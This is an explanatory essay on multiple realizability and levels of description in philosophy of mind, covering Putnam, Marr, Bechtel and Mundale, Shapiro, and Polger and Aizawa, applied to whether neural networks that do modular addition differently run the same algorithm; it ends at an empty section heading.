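# Level of description and whether different neural network mechanisms are the same algorithm

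## Multiple realizability, levels of description and neural network circuits

Two neural networks can do the same task equally well but work differently inside. Do they run two algorithms, or one algorithm in two forms? Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s over a similar question about multiple realizability, the thesis that different kinds of mechanism can produce the same function or mental state.

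In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to zero after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Two of the networks, built to slightly different designs, both added without error. From their internal workings, the team concluded that they used different algorithms, which it called the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analysed both kinds of network, including one network from the earlier study, and described them as running a single abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences.

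Whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends on the level of description. Descriptions differ in grain, which is how many distinctions they draw. The networks differ under a fine-grained description but match under a coarse enough one. The remaining question is whether some grain is the right one for calling two procedures the same, and it came up for brains long before anyone looked inside a trained network.

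### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1967 and reprinted it as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He was arguing against the mind–brain identity theory of the 1950s, which held that a sensation such as pain is identical to a state of the brain. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, compares this claim to the identity of water and H2O, where all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

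Putnam treated the identity theory, which says that pain is a brain state, as an empirical hypothesis and asked what would have to be true for it to hold. He did not object that "pain" and "brain state" differ in meaning, since "temperature" and "mean molecular kinetic energy" also differ in meaning even though they are the same thing. For the theory to hold, there would have to be some physical-chemical state that an organism is in exactly when it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state, despite their very different brains, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. The match would also have to hold as a matter of natural law, so that it covered any extraterrestrial life that feels pain.

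He granted that this could happen. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have nearly identical structures. But the identity theorist makes the same claim about every psychological state, not only pain, so a single counterexample is enough. Putnam's candidate was hunger. If "hungry" applies to both a mammal and an octopus but corresponds to a different physical state in each, the theory fails. A defender could still define "mammal state or octopus state" as one physical state. Putnam dismissed this reply as ad hoc, without much argument.

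A better reply along similar lines comes from David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability*. In 1969 he pointed out that identity claims can be relative to a domain. Pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as each week has only one winning lottery number but the number changes from week to week. Temperature is likewise one microphysical quantity in a gas, a different one in a solid and a third in a plasma. Lewis's reply keeps the identities but gives up the claim Putnam had attacked, that a single physical state is common to all creatures in pain.

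Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, a view that became functionalism. An organism is in such a state because of how its inputs, internal states and behaviour are related, whatever the organism is made of. Putnam specified these relations with a table that gives the probability of every next state and output for each combination of internal state and sensory input. He used the term Description for a true statement that a system has states related as such a table specifies. One system can satisfy many tables at once, so he had to define its functional organization relative to a Description. He also remarked in passing that everything is an automaton of this sort under some Description. The remark plays little part in his case against the identity theory, but it matters a good deal for neural networks, where the worry is that one mechanism fits several algorithms.

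Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used multiple realizability to argue against the idea that psychology and economics must reduce to physics. A law about monetary exchange covers payment in wampum, in dollar bills and by cheque. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list of alternatives that appears in no law of physics. Fodor still held that each individual payment is a physical event.

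A function's realizer is the mechanism that produces it in a particular system. Polger's examples are the human hippocampus and the mushroom bodies of a bee's brain, two very different structures that both support memory. His definition requires the realizers to be "relevantly different", and most of the later argument is about which differences are relevant. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, for instance, argued in 1999 that realizers look different only because researchers describe brains at a finer grain than mental states.

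### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, introduced the terms most people now use for levels of description. He explains them with the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982).

The top level describes what a cash register computes and why. It computes addition because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. The middle level describes how the register represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to add them. A register usually works with decimal digits, adding the rightmost ones first and carrying when a column exceeds nine.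 The bottom level describes the machine's physical form. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, though only the register uses wires and transistors to do it.

The dispute about networks concerns the middle level, the algorithm. Nobody doubts that the two networks in the modular addition case compute the same function and differ in their physical details (here, the numbers stored in them).

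Marr's middle level covers a wider range of descriptions than the cash register example suggests. Marr noted that a pocket calculator typically adds in decimal, while a general-purpose computer converts to binary first. He counts the choice of representation as part of the middle level, so on his scheme the two machines differ there. Yet both add column by column and carry, so a description that leaves out the base of the number system fits both. Marr had earlier split the middle level in two. His *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* lists four levels, with one for the algorithm and another for the algorithm as committed to particular mechanisms. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of AI consciousness, treat each level as a coarser description of the one below, with many physical implementations mapping to one algorithm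 and many algorithms mapping to one function. If that is right, the three levels are a convenient selection from a longer series.

Marr also thought that researchers could find out which algorithm a system uses by pushing it to its limits or withholding information from it, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under those conditions. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. They proposed a different algorithm without changing their account of what the brain was computing.

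Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the bottom level of this scheme is well understood for neural networks, since computer hardware follows simple rules. They add that people tend to think they know the top level too, because the designers chose the training objective. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, but the procedure those numbers implement is still mostly unknown.

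### What is inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in numbers from earlier layers and passes on new ones. The network multiplies the values passing through it by its weights, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and they change with the input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at a time. The network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they are arranged.

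Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the modular addition networks, each integer from 0 to 58 is its own token. The network first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token. Attention then moves information between positions in the input. If "baseball" comes earlier in a sentence, attention can bring that context to "bat", and the numbers for "bat" lose their connection with animals. Other layers transform the numbers at each position separately.

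A network's last step produces logits, one score for each possible output. A network that adds modulo 59 produces 59 logits, and its answer is the number with the highest score.

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something at some stage of its computation, and it usually involves more than one neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions or shapes in the space of all a layer's activations. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces its behaviour on a given task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are the places in the architecture where computation happens, from features, which are the variables that the activations encode. Components can be listed from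 the architecture, but researchers have to hypothesize what the features are. A circuit links features through components, so two circuits might use different components and still compute with the same variables.

A network's activations can contain information that the network does not use. To test whether it uses the information, a researcher sets an activation to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. Suppose a network is computing 10 + 3. The researcher runs it separately on 20 + 3, copies some of the activations from that run into the first one, and lets the calculation finish. If the answer changes from 13 to 23, those activations carried the first number. If it stays at 13, either they did not carry it or other parts of the network compensated for the change. This technique is called activation patching. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes using it to locate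 the components that directly or indirectly affect an output, by measuring how far the prediction shifts after the swap. Software for this is now common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point to TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store, change, remove or replace activations while a model runs.

A successful intervention shows that something affects the output, but it does not rule out other causes. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers can make a model refuse requests more or less often by intervening on a direction in its activation space, but the model may well encode refusal in other ways that nobody has identified yet.

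### Same outputs, same procedure, same parts

People who compare two networks often fail to distinguish whether the networks give the same outputs, use the same procedure, or have the same parts.

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated set. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so a researcher can check them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so behavioural comparisons of language models rely on finite test sets and leave open whether the models agree on other inputs. Equivalence also depends on what counts as the output. Zhong and colleagues found that their two networks gave the same answers, but that the scores (logits) for the correct answer followed different patterns. The networks are therefore equivalent if the output is the answer, but not if it is the full list of logits.

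Sameness of parts is the easiest kind of sameness to check and the least informative. Two networks with identical weights in an identical arrangement use the same procedure and give the same outputs. Otherwise, parts are a poor guide to the algorithm. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, changes how the network is written down but not what it computes. Conversely, Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to a network's settings or random starting weights were enough to make training produce a different algorithm on the same training data.

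Two systems can produce the same output by different procedures. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on the use of language models in linguistics, discusses the objection, raised by several of them, that a model that matches human behaviour may still process sentences by a different algorithm. Inferring the same output from the same procedure is safer, but it can also fail, because two networks can follow the same procedure with different amounts of error.

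Questions about output and parts have fairly definite answers once the inputs, outputs and list of parts are fixed. The question about procedure also depends on a level of description, which researchers have to choose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no level is uniquely mechanistic, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention. That seems right as advice for studying a single network. But if two researchers choose different levels and both make good predictions, it does not yet tell them whether their networks run the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call what two networks may share an "interpretation" rather than an "algorithm", and an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction. When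 they tried to define equivalence without choosing a level, the definitions gave pathological results.

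## The argument that multiple realizability rests on mismatched grain

Putnam compared hunger in mammals with hunger in octopuses and concluded that one mental state probably has two physical forms. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, objected that such comparisons describe the hunger loosely and the brains in detail. The brains would also match if described loosely, and the hunger would differ between the species if described in detail.

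Bechtel and Mundale had made the same case more briefly at a conference, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997). They were partly objecting to a practical conclusion that many philosophers had drawn from multiple realizability, that psychologists could learn little from neuroscience about how the mind works. They thought the record of neuroscience showed otherwise.

### The argument step by step

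The argument has three premises. First, species as distantly related as humans and octopuses share a mental state only when that state is described coarsely. Second, their brain states differ only when described finely. Third, when mental states and brain states are described at the same grain, whether coarse or fine, they tend to correspond one to one. If all three premises are true, someone who finds one mental state with many realizers has probably described the mental state coarsely and the brain states finely.

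Under a coarse description, hunger is a state that makes an animal look for food, and both a human and an octopus can be in it. But the two animals look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions, so under a finer description their hungers are different states. Bechtel and Mundale think the same is true of brain states. If we describe them coarsely, activity in corresponding brain areas is the same state in different species. Under a very fine description, brain states differ between individuals, and even in one individual at different times. Putnam's conclusion that different species can share a psychological state without sharing a brain state follows only if hunger is described coarsely and the brain finely.

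Functionalists propose defining mental states by what they do, but this doesn't settle how fine-grained the definitions should be. The belief that it is about to rain could be defined broadly, as making people avoid getting wet, or narrowly, as making them look for an umbrella. Two people may share the belief under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

The premise about mental states has some independent support. According to *Multiple Realizability*, Nick Zangwill argued in 1992 that species differ so much in their senses and movements that their mental states have different causes and effects at all but the coarsest level of description. Functionalists can't easily resist this, because they identify mental states by their causes and effects. But they can accept the premise and still defend the coarse description as the useful one. Ned Block argued along these lines in 1978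 that psychologists lose most of their generalizations if they narrow each mental kind until it matches one physical kind.

The premise about pairing is the doubtful one. Bechtel and Mundale word it cautiously, saying that multiple realizability looks "far less plausible" at a constant grain and is a bad wager, which leaves room for some genuine cases. But they also suggest that when two brains differ and their mental states seem the same, this is usually because nobody has described the mental states finely enough. Anyone who always accepts that explanation will never find a counterexample to the premise.

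### The evidence from brain mapping

Putnam took brain states to be physical-chemical states of the brain, without saying what they were. Bechtel and Mundale call this notion "something of a philosopher's fiction". They point out that neuroscientists mostly study activity in some part of the brain, so a lot depends on how researchers divide the brain into parts.

Korbinian Brodmann published one of the best-known brain maps in 1909. He divided the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 47 areas according to their cell types and the thickness of their cell layers. He also compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave what he took to be the same area the same number in each species. His grain was already coarse enough to find one brain area in many kinds of animal.

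Brodmann drew his boundaries from anatomy alone, though he said his ultimate aim was a theory of function. Later researchers relied on features more closely tied to function. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque, in a region that Brodmann had divided mainly into three. Cell structure helped identify only a minority of the 32. About half could be identified by the orderly way they map the visual field, and nearly all by their connections with other areas.

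Bechtel and Mundale argue that other methods also assume a common brain organization. Paul Broca's patient "Tan" lost articulate speech after damage to part of the left frontal lobe, and neurologists inferred what that part does in everyone else. Brain-imaging studies fit different people's brains to a common coordinate system and average the activity, which would show little if each person used a different part of the brain for the task. Research on monkeys has also changed how psychologists divide up human vision. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish a pathway that processes what an object is from one that processes where it is. Later work found much more interaction between the pathways than this suggested, but Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed the division from behaviour alone.

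This evidence risks being circular. If researchers use function to decide which areas are the same, those areas can be expected to have the same functions. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, raises this objection to a related argument. He says that a scheme that counts mechanisms as physically alike whenever they do the same job begs the question against multiple realizability. Brodmann's map mostly avoids this problem because he drew it from cell structure. Damage that produces the predicted deficit in a new species is also independent evidence.

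The larger problem is that this evidence doesn't extend to the octopus. All of Brodmann's species were mammals, and the research on vision concerned monkeys and humans. Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, argued that such similarities are the wrong evidence because the brain structures are homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. Two mammals may process vision the same way because their ancestor did, even if other ways are possible. Kim held that the relevant traits are homoplasious ones, which resemble each other but evolved separately. If the same mechanism repeatedly evolved separately, that would suggest that other mechanisms can't easily perform the function.

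Mark Couch defended Bechtel and Mundale in 2004. According to *Multiple Realizability*, he argued that a believer in multiple realization has to show both that the physical states differ in kind and that their functions are identical, so an opponent may attack either claim. The brain maps are used against the first claim. Couch attacked the second in the case of primate and octopus eyes, which have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently. They therefore respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, so their functions are similar but not identical.

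These eyes evolved separately, so Couch's example is the kind Kim asked for, but it supports only half of the pairing premise. It shows that two different mechanisms have different functions at a fine grain. It doesn't show whether they would count as one mechanism at the coarse grain where both have the function of seeing. Putnam had used the same pair of eyes as an example of nearly identical structures, and whether they count as similar or different depends on the grain.

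Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who defends multiple realization, disputed the use of brain mapping more generally. In *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009), he denied that claims about psychological function play the role in these studies that Bechtel and Mundale say they do, and that multiple realization would prevent comparisons of brains across species. A distinction he drew in an online discussion, *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, seems more damaging. A function can occur in the same place in every brain and still be realized in different ways. Brain maps are good evidence of where a function occurs, but researchers have to study an area's circuitry to find out whether it works the same way in a macaque and a human.

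In 2010, Carrie Figdor pointed to imaging studies in which the location of brain activity differs between subjects, or between one subject's attempts at the same task. Neuroscientists borrowed the word "degeneracy" from biology to describe structurally different elements that perform the same function. Figdor took their use of the term as evidence that they don't assume multiple realization is false.

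### What it means to keep the grain the same

Even with better evidence about brains, the constant-grain rule would still need a definition. Aizawa asked for one in *What is "the grain problem"?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog. He could see how grain works in psychology, where vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision (colour vision with three types of receptor) form a series in which each item is a kind of the one before. He could find no matching series for the brain. Brain cells, neurons and pyramidal cells also go from general to specific, but nothing links those steps to the steps from vision to trichromatic vision.

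Pete Mandik proposed a series of psychological descriptions and a series of neural ones that do seem to match. Seeing would go with visual processing beyond the retina, identifying an object by sight with processing in one pathway of the visual cortex, and identifying it by colour with processing in V4, a single area of that pathway. Aizawa agreed that this made some sense, but it works only for animals whose brains have those parts. Bechtel and Mundale's scale needs a suitable description of the brain at every step, from a hunger that humans and octopuses share down to one person's hunger at a particular moment.

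Another participant, Brandon Towl, suggested that a coarse brain state might be a statistical property of a whole population of neurons. In brain areas that control movement, the location and connections of individual neurons vary a lot between brains, while some statistical properties of the population stay stable and correlate with the direction of an intended movement. Aizawa objected that a detailed wiring pattern isn't a kind of population code in the way that trichromatic vision is a kind of vision. The objection is weaker here, because an average is coarser than a list of every neuron's activity in the sense that the list determines the average and many different lists give the same one. This puts some descriptions of the brain in order from fine to coarse, but it doesn't show which of them is as coarse as "hungry".

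If grain is measured by counting distinctions, multiple realizability doesn't require a mismatch in grain. Suppose psychologists sort four animals into two groups by how they feed, putting A with B and C with D, while neuroscientists sort them into two groups by their brains, putting A with C and B with D. Each side has drawn one distinction, so neither description is finer by that measure. Yet each way of feeding occurs with both kinds of brain, so each is multiply realized.

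Weiskopf points out that a coarse function can have several coarse mechanisms and a fine function several fine ones. He calls two classifications "aligned" when each category in one corresponds to exactly one category in the other. If the rule's "same grain" means that the classifications are aligned, the pairing premise is true by definition and gives no information about brains. If it means something weaker, the four animals are a counterexample to the premise.

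In *Multiple realization and the commensurability of taxonomies*, Zerilli (2019) raises a similar objection. He grants that the rule seems to express an important insight, but argues that its terms make it impossible to follow. He also finds it misleading, because it suggests that applying the rule virtually guarantees that mind and brain are identical. Aizawa had also noticed this apparent guarantee and remarked that it would be "big news" if every mental state, at any grain, had a single kind of realizer. Zerilli would replace grain matching with a principled way to decide which differences between realizers count, and he sees the beginnings of one in Lawrence Shapiro's work on causal relevance.

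A defender of the rule can treat it as advice about research. According to *Multiple Realizability*, Bechtel and Robert McCauley argued in 1999 that scientists usually adopt identity claims early, as working hypotheses to guide later research. A researcher who finds one mental state with two mechanisms would then look for an unnoticed mental difference. Couch observes that psychologists often do this. The advice doesn't guarantee that they will find a difference, and it doesn't require a common scale.

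Taken as advice, though, the rule no longer shows that multiple realizability is false. Aizawa and Carl Gillett argued in 2011 that when scientists discover two mechanisms for one psychological kind, they sometimes split the kind in two and sometimes keep it, depending partly on what psychologists need it for.

### How a purpose can fix the grain

Bechtel and Mundale gave a second explanation for why multiple realizability looked plausible, which better answers the request for a definition. They said philosophers had asked whether mental states and brain states were the same without fixing a purpose for the comparison. Without one, the question has no definite answer. For example, a hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same state if the purpose is to predict whether they will look for food, but not if it is to predict what they will eat.

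Suppose a researcher wants to use experiments on monkeys to predict the effects of brain damage in people. That purpose determines both which deficits to group together and which brain areas to treat as the same. The fineness of the two groupings can't be measured in a common unit, but both can be judged by whether the predictions come true. This answers much of Aizawa's objection. It also removes the guarantee that worried Zerilli, because damage to corresponding areas could cause different deficits. The pairing premise then becomes an empirical claim that must be checked separately for each purpose.

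Checking it this way creates a problem for Bechtel and Mundale, since some purposes require mixing grains. Weiskopf gives the example of Mach bands, the light and dark stripes that people see at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. Horseshoe crabs and cats perceive them too. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated receptor dampens the signals from its neighbours and so exaggerates contrast. The inhibition comes from a seemingly random tangle of branching fibres between neighbouring units of the eye in the horseshoe crab, and from a layer of specialized cells with orderly connections in mammals. The chemical messengers also differ, with histamine used in the crab and GABA in mammals.

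Explaining why these animals see the bands at all requires only the coarse mechanism, lateral inhibition, which is the same in both, while explaining exactly how the bands look to one species requires the fine details of its inhibition. In each case the function and the mechanism are described at the same grain, as Bechtel and Mundale recommend. But a researcher who wants to know how an unfamiliar eye produces lateral inhibition will start with one function and a list of possible mechanisms, then use experiments to rule some out. This researcher benefits from describing the function coarsely and the mechanisms finely. Weiskopf warns that lateral inhibition in the retina may not be the right explanation of Mach bands, but his point does not depend on that explanation, since both eyes perform the inhibition whether or not it causes the bands.

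Lateral inhibition is the mechanism when we explain Mach bands and the function when we explain how the cells are wired. Whether the crab and the cat have the same mechanism or different ones depends on which of these we want to explain. Algorithms have the same middle position in Marr's scheme, between computation and implementation.

Even a narrow description of the function can fit more than one circuit. Weiskopf cites simulations by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder of a three-neuron network that produces a digestive rhythm in lobsters. They varied the number, types and strengths of its connections, and 452,516 of the simulated networks produced a suitable rhythm, even under strict criteria for matching the bursts of activity recorded in experiments. Bechtel and Mundale could reply that a still finer description might separate these networks, perhaps by how they respond to some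 disturbance, but a researcher interested only in the rhythm has no reason to use one. The better reply is that many of the networks may differ too little to count as different mechanisms. Deciding this requires a separate test of which differences are relevant, such as the ones Shapiro and Thomas Polger have proposed.

### The argument applied to neural networks

The three premises apply to artificial networks with little change. Two networks do the same thing only if their behaviour is described coarsely, such as by which answers they give, and have different circuits only if the circuits are described finely. When both are described at the same grain, each behaviour tends to correspond to one circuit. So anyone who reports that two networks do one task by different algorithms has probably described the task more coarsely than the circuits.

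The modular addition networks fit this argument quite well at first sight. They give the same answers, but their logits follow different patterns, so the networks differ in behaviour as well as in circuits. Bechtel and Mundale would have advised researchers to look for such a difference in behaviour.

Networks are easier to study than brains in some respects. Researchers can read every weight and activation, so they have a complete description at the finest grain and can compute coarser ones from it. They still have no scale for judging which description of a circuit is as coarse as "gives the same answers", so they must again choose a grain to suit their purpose. For an engineer who wants to know whether a repair that works on one network will work on another, two circuits are the same if the corresponding change has the same effect in both. Someone who wants to predict the size of every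 logit must draw more distinctions.

Kim's objection also has a counterpart for neural networks, which affects which pairs are worth comparing. If engineers copy a trained network and train each copy a little further on different data, the copies may share a circuit because they started with the same weights, which is like homology. A circuit that appears in two networks with separate training and different architectures is better evidence that the task favours that algorithm, though shared training data could still be responsible. Aizawa's distinction between place and construction also applies, since two networks may both do the important computation in their second layer but do it differently.

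The breadth of the task also matters. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that brain functions are so entangled with the brain's metabolism that few other physical systems could perform them. But it allows that very specific capacities, tested under restricted conditions, may have several realizers, because fewer properties of the system matter. It cites neural network models as fairly successful examples. Modular addition is a very specific capacity, so different algorithms for it would be weak evidence that networks also differ in how they carry out something as broad as conversation.

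The hardest condition for the grain argument to meet is that the coarse description must be true of both circuits in more than a trivial way. "Takes in two numbers and gives their sum" covers every network that adds, but only restates the task. "Runs the Clock or the Pizza" covers both algorithms by listing them, much like the "mammal state or octopus state" that Putnam dismissed as ad hoc. Researchers can also make a description fit both circuits by loosening the rule that matches network states to the algorithm's variables. A formal result establishes that, without limits on that rule, almost any network can count as running almost any algorithm.

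A useful coarse description makes a falsifiable claim about what happens inside the networks. Suppose the claim is that both networks combine the two inputs into a value that depends only on their sum, then use that value to choose the answer. A researcher can test this in each network by activation patching, copying the activations thought to hold the value from one run into another. Copying them from a run on 9 + 4 into a run on 10 + 3 should leave everything downstream unchanged, since both sums are 13, while copying them from a run with a different sum should change the answer to that sum. If both networks pass these tests across the full range of inputs, that is good evidence that they share a procedure at this grain, however different their neurons look. If only one passes, the description is false of the other. The researcher may then try a coarser description, but if the only one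 that fits both networks is the task itself, the argument has failed for those two networks.

The pairing can also fail at a fine grain. A network and a copy with its neurons reordered produce identical outputs, so the advice to look for a hidden difference in behaviour doesn't help. Nobody would call them different algorithms, but that depends on a judgement about which differences matter, which the constant-grain rule doesn't supply.

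## Which differences between mechanisms count

In a 2000 article, Lawrence Shapiro proposed a way to judge which differences between mechanisms count. He asked what the mechanisms' properties contribute to the function, rather than how finely to describe the mechanisms. On his view, two realizers of a function are distinct only if they differ in properties that "make a difference to how they contribute to the capacity under investigation" (quoted in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*).

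Shapiro's example was the corkscrew. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are one realization, because colour does nothing to remove a cork. He said the same of two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, since both metals are rigid enough for the job. But a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are two realizations. The waiter's model is a lever that rests on the lip of the bottle, while the winged model has a rack and pinion. Pushing down its two arms turns toothed wheels, which lift a toothed shaft and the cork.

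### Shapiro's dilemma

Shapiro went on to doubt that even the second pair gives science one kind with two realizations. If two mechanisms share the properties that matter for a function, they are a single realization of it. If they don't, they belong to different kinds, and it is unclear why anyone should group them. Scientists usually group things because they expect to find generalizations that hold for the whole group. Mechanisms that share little except their function will support few such generalizations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Multiple Realizability* reports that Shapiro called those few "numbingly dull". One is that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice.

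Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replied that nature is full of functions with truly different mechanisms. Natural selection acts on structures through their effects, so it doesn't favour either of two structures with the same effects, and over time different mechanisms for one function become very likely. Most genes are made of DNA, but those of retroviruses are made of RNA, and prions pass on their shape without DNA or RNA. Training a neural network resembles selection because the usual objective depends on the network's outputs, not its circuits. The resemblance is only partial, because each training step adjusts the existing weights, so the network's present structure affects what it becomes.

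Rosenberg's reply does not address the other half of the dilemma, the complaint that such mechanisms have nothing interesting in common. Weiskopf answers it with lateral inhibition, which occurs in the eyes of crabs and mammals, in the human sense of touch, and in silicon chips that engineers designed as artificial retinas. The chips contain no neurotransmitters, so a drug that blocks neurotransmitters would have no effect on them. Yet lateral inhibition sharpens contrast in all these systems, a discovery much more informative than the remark about mousetraps. Weiskopf concludes that we have to settle case by case whether a function picks out a useful kind.

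Saying that two networks share an algorithm is useful if it helps researchers predict something besides the outputs they already knew to be the same, such as which inputs will cause errors once part of a network is damaged.

### Polger and Shapiro's conditions

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned the idea into four conditions, which they restate in a post for the Blog of the APA, *On Multiple Realization* (2017). The conditions refer to two systems of classification, S₁ and S₂, which usually come from different sciences. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

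1. S₁ puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. S₂ puts As and Bs in different kinds.
3. The factors that make S₂ separate them are among the factors that make S₁ group them together.
4. The relevant variation that S₂ finds between As and Bs is distinct from the variation that S₁ finds within its own kind.

Suppose S₁ sorts kitchen tools by use and S₂ sorts mechanisms by mechanical principle. The waiter's corkscrew and the winged corkscrew meet the first condition because they have the same use, and the second because they work on different principles. They meet the third because the parts that distinguish them in S₂, the lever in the waiter's model and the rack and pinion in the winged one, are also what enable them to remove corks and so make them corkscrews. Polger and Shapiro call such things "differently the same". Two corkscrews that differ only in colour fail the third condition, even if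 some other system classifies objects by colour, because their colour doesn't help them remove corks.

The fourth condition excludes differences of degree. A waiter's corkscrew with a slightly longer lever pulls corks a little more easily, but that is ordinary variation among waiter's corkscrews. Shapiro's own example is two spring-driven watches, one fast and one slow because their springs differ slightly in length. The difference in the springs explains only the difference in timekeeping. A digital watch differs from both in far more than its accuracy, so it is a separate realization. The waiter's and winged corkscrews also meet the condition, because a lever and a rack and pinion differ in much more than how well they pull.

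In a 2012 version of this condition, the variation in S₂ had to be "greater than" the variation in S₁. Applying it meant comparing amounts of difference across two sciences, which takes the common scale that the constant-grain rule lacked. Polger and Shapiro changed the wording to "distinct from", which requires only that the difference between the mechanisms amount to more than a difference in performance.

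The fourth condition matters most in a much-discussed experiment in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, though less well than normal. Defenders of multiple realization took this as one function realized in two ways, but Shapiro argued that the differences between the brains explain only the differences in vision, like the springs in the two watches. Polger notes in his entry on *Multiple Realizability* that the rewired area had also developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area.

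Polger and Shapiro conclude that genuine multiple realization is fairly rare, though they accept some cases, including camera eyes and compound eyes. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* adopts their conditions but argues that many more biological cases satisfy them. Such disagreement may arise partly from an ambiguity that Mark Couch pointed out in 2018. Polger and Shapiro sometimes let the scientists who study the realizers decide which differences are relevant, and sometimes call a difference relevant if it helps explain the function. These two standards may not always pick out the same differences. Researchers have no settled classification of neural network circuits, so for now judgments about neural networks have to rely mostly on the second standard.

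### Aizawa and Gillett's account

Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett require less for multiple realization. On their account, properties of a thing's parts realize a property of the whole when together they give the whole the powers that define that property. The property is multiply realized when different sets of lower-level properties realize it in different cases and those sets belong to the same scientific level. The sets don't have to differ in kind or by much.

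*The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa, 2022) gives an example from chemistry. A hydrogen molecule has no dipole moment, meaning neither end is more negative than the other, because its two atoms attract electrons equally strongly. The same is true of an oxygen molecule. But oxygen atoms attract electrons more strongly than hydrogen atoms do, so different atomic properties produce the same zero dipole moment.

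Gillett's treatment of the corkscrews differs from Shapiro's in the same way. Shapiro considers only rigidity, which the steel and aluminium corkscrews share. Gillett also considers the atoms and bonds that make each metal rigid, and since these differ, he counts two realizations. Polger and Shapiro object that such a view lets any variation count, even "a difference of a single molecule". Aizawa denies this, citing Gillett's example of an aluminium corkscrew with a trace element that tints it yellow but doesn't affect its strength. The trace element doesn't help remove corks, so it doesn't add a realization.

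Polger and Shapiro count a difference as relevant only if it changes how a thing performs its function, whereas Aizawa and Gillett require only that the differing properties help produce the function. Aizawa adds that claims about realization always concern a particular level, so two things can be different realizations at the level of atoms but the same realization at the level of levers and gears. If each side names its level, much of the dispute about steel and aluminium disappears.

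More of it remains in the cases that Aizawa calls compensatory differences. Where two properties jointly determine a third, a change in one can offset a change in the other. The electrical resistance of a uniform wire, for example, is

R = ρL / A

where ρ depends on the material, L is the wire's length and A is the area of its cross-section. A wire twice as long and with twice the cross-section has exactly the same resistance.

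This is a better counterexample to the grain argument than hunger in humans and octopuses, because the two resistances match exactly, whereas Bechtel and Mundale could say that the two hungers match only under a loose description. The example also avoids Shapiro's dilemma. The properties that produce the wires' resistance differ, but physicists still have a good reason to group the wires, because both carry the same current at the same voltage.

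Polger and Shapiro's conditions give a less obvious result. The wires have the same resistance, their lengths and areas determine it, and the differences in length and area don't correspond to differences in resistance. That appears to satisfy every condition but the second. The wires satisfy that one only if some science treats a one-metre wire and a two-metre wire as different kinds of thing, and physicists would probably call them wires of different sizes. So the two accounts disagree here about whether a difference in quantity can be enough.

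Uncontested cases are harder to find in psychology. Aizawa and Gillett proposed human colour vision as one. The light-sensitive pigment in the eye's red cones comes in slightly different forms, which respond most strongly to slightly different wavelengths, and men with either form can pass the standard test for normal colour vision. But a more sensitive test finds small differences in how they match colours, so Polger and Shapiro dismiss the case. Aizawa now relies more on transducin, a protein that passes the signal on after the pigment has absorbed light. Differences in transducin therefore don't affect which wavelengths the pigment absorbs, so two people could have different transducin and discriminate colours identically. This answers the objection, but Aizawa infers from known mutations that the protein's relevant properties are likely to vary, and cites no measurements of them.

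### Four differences between networks

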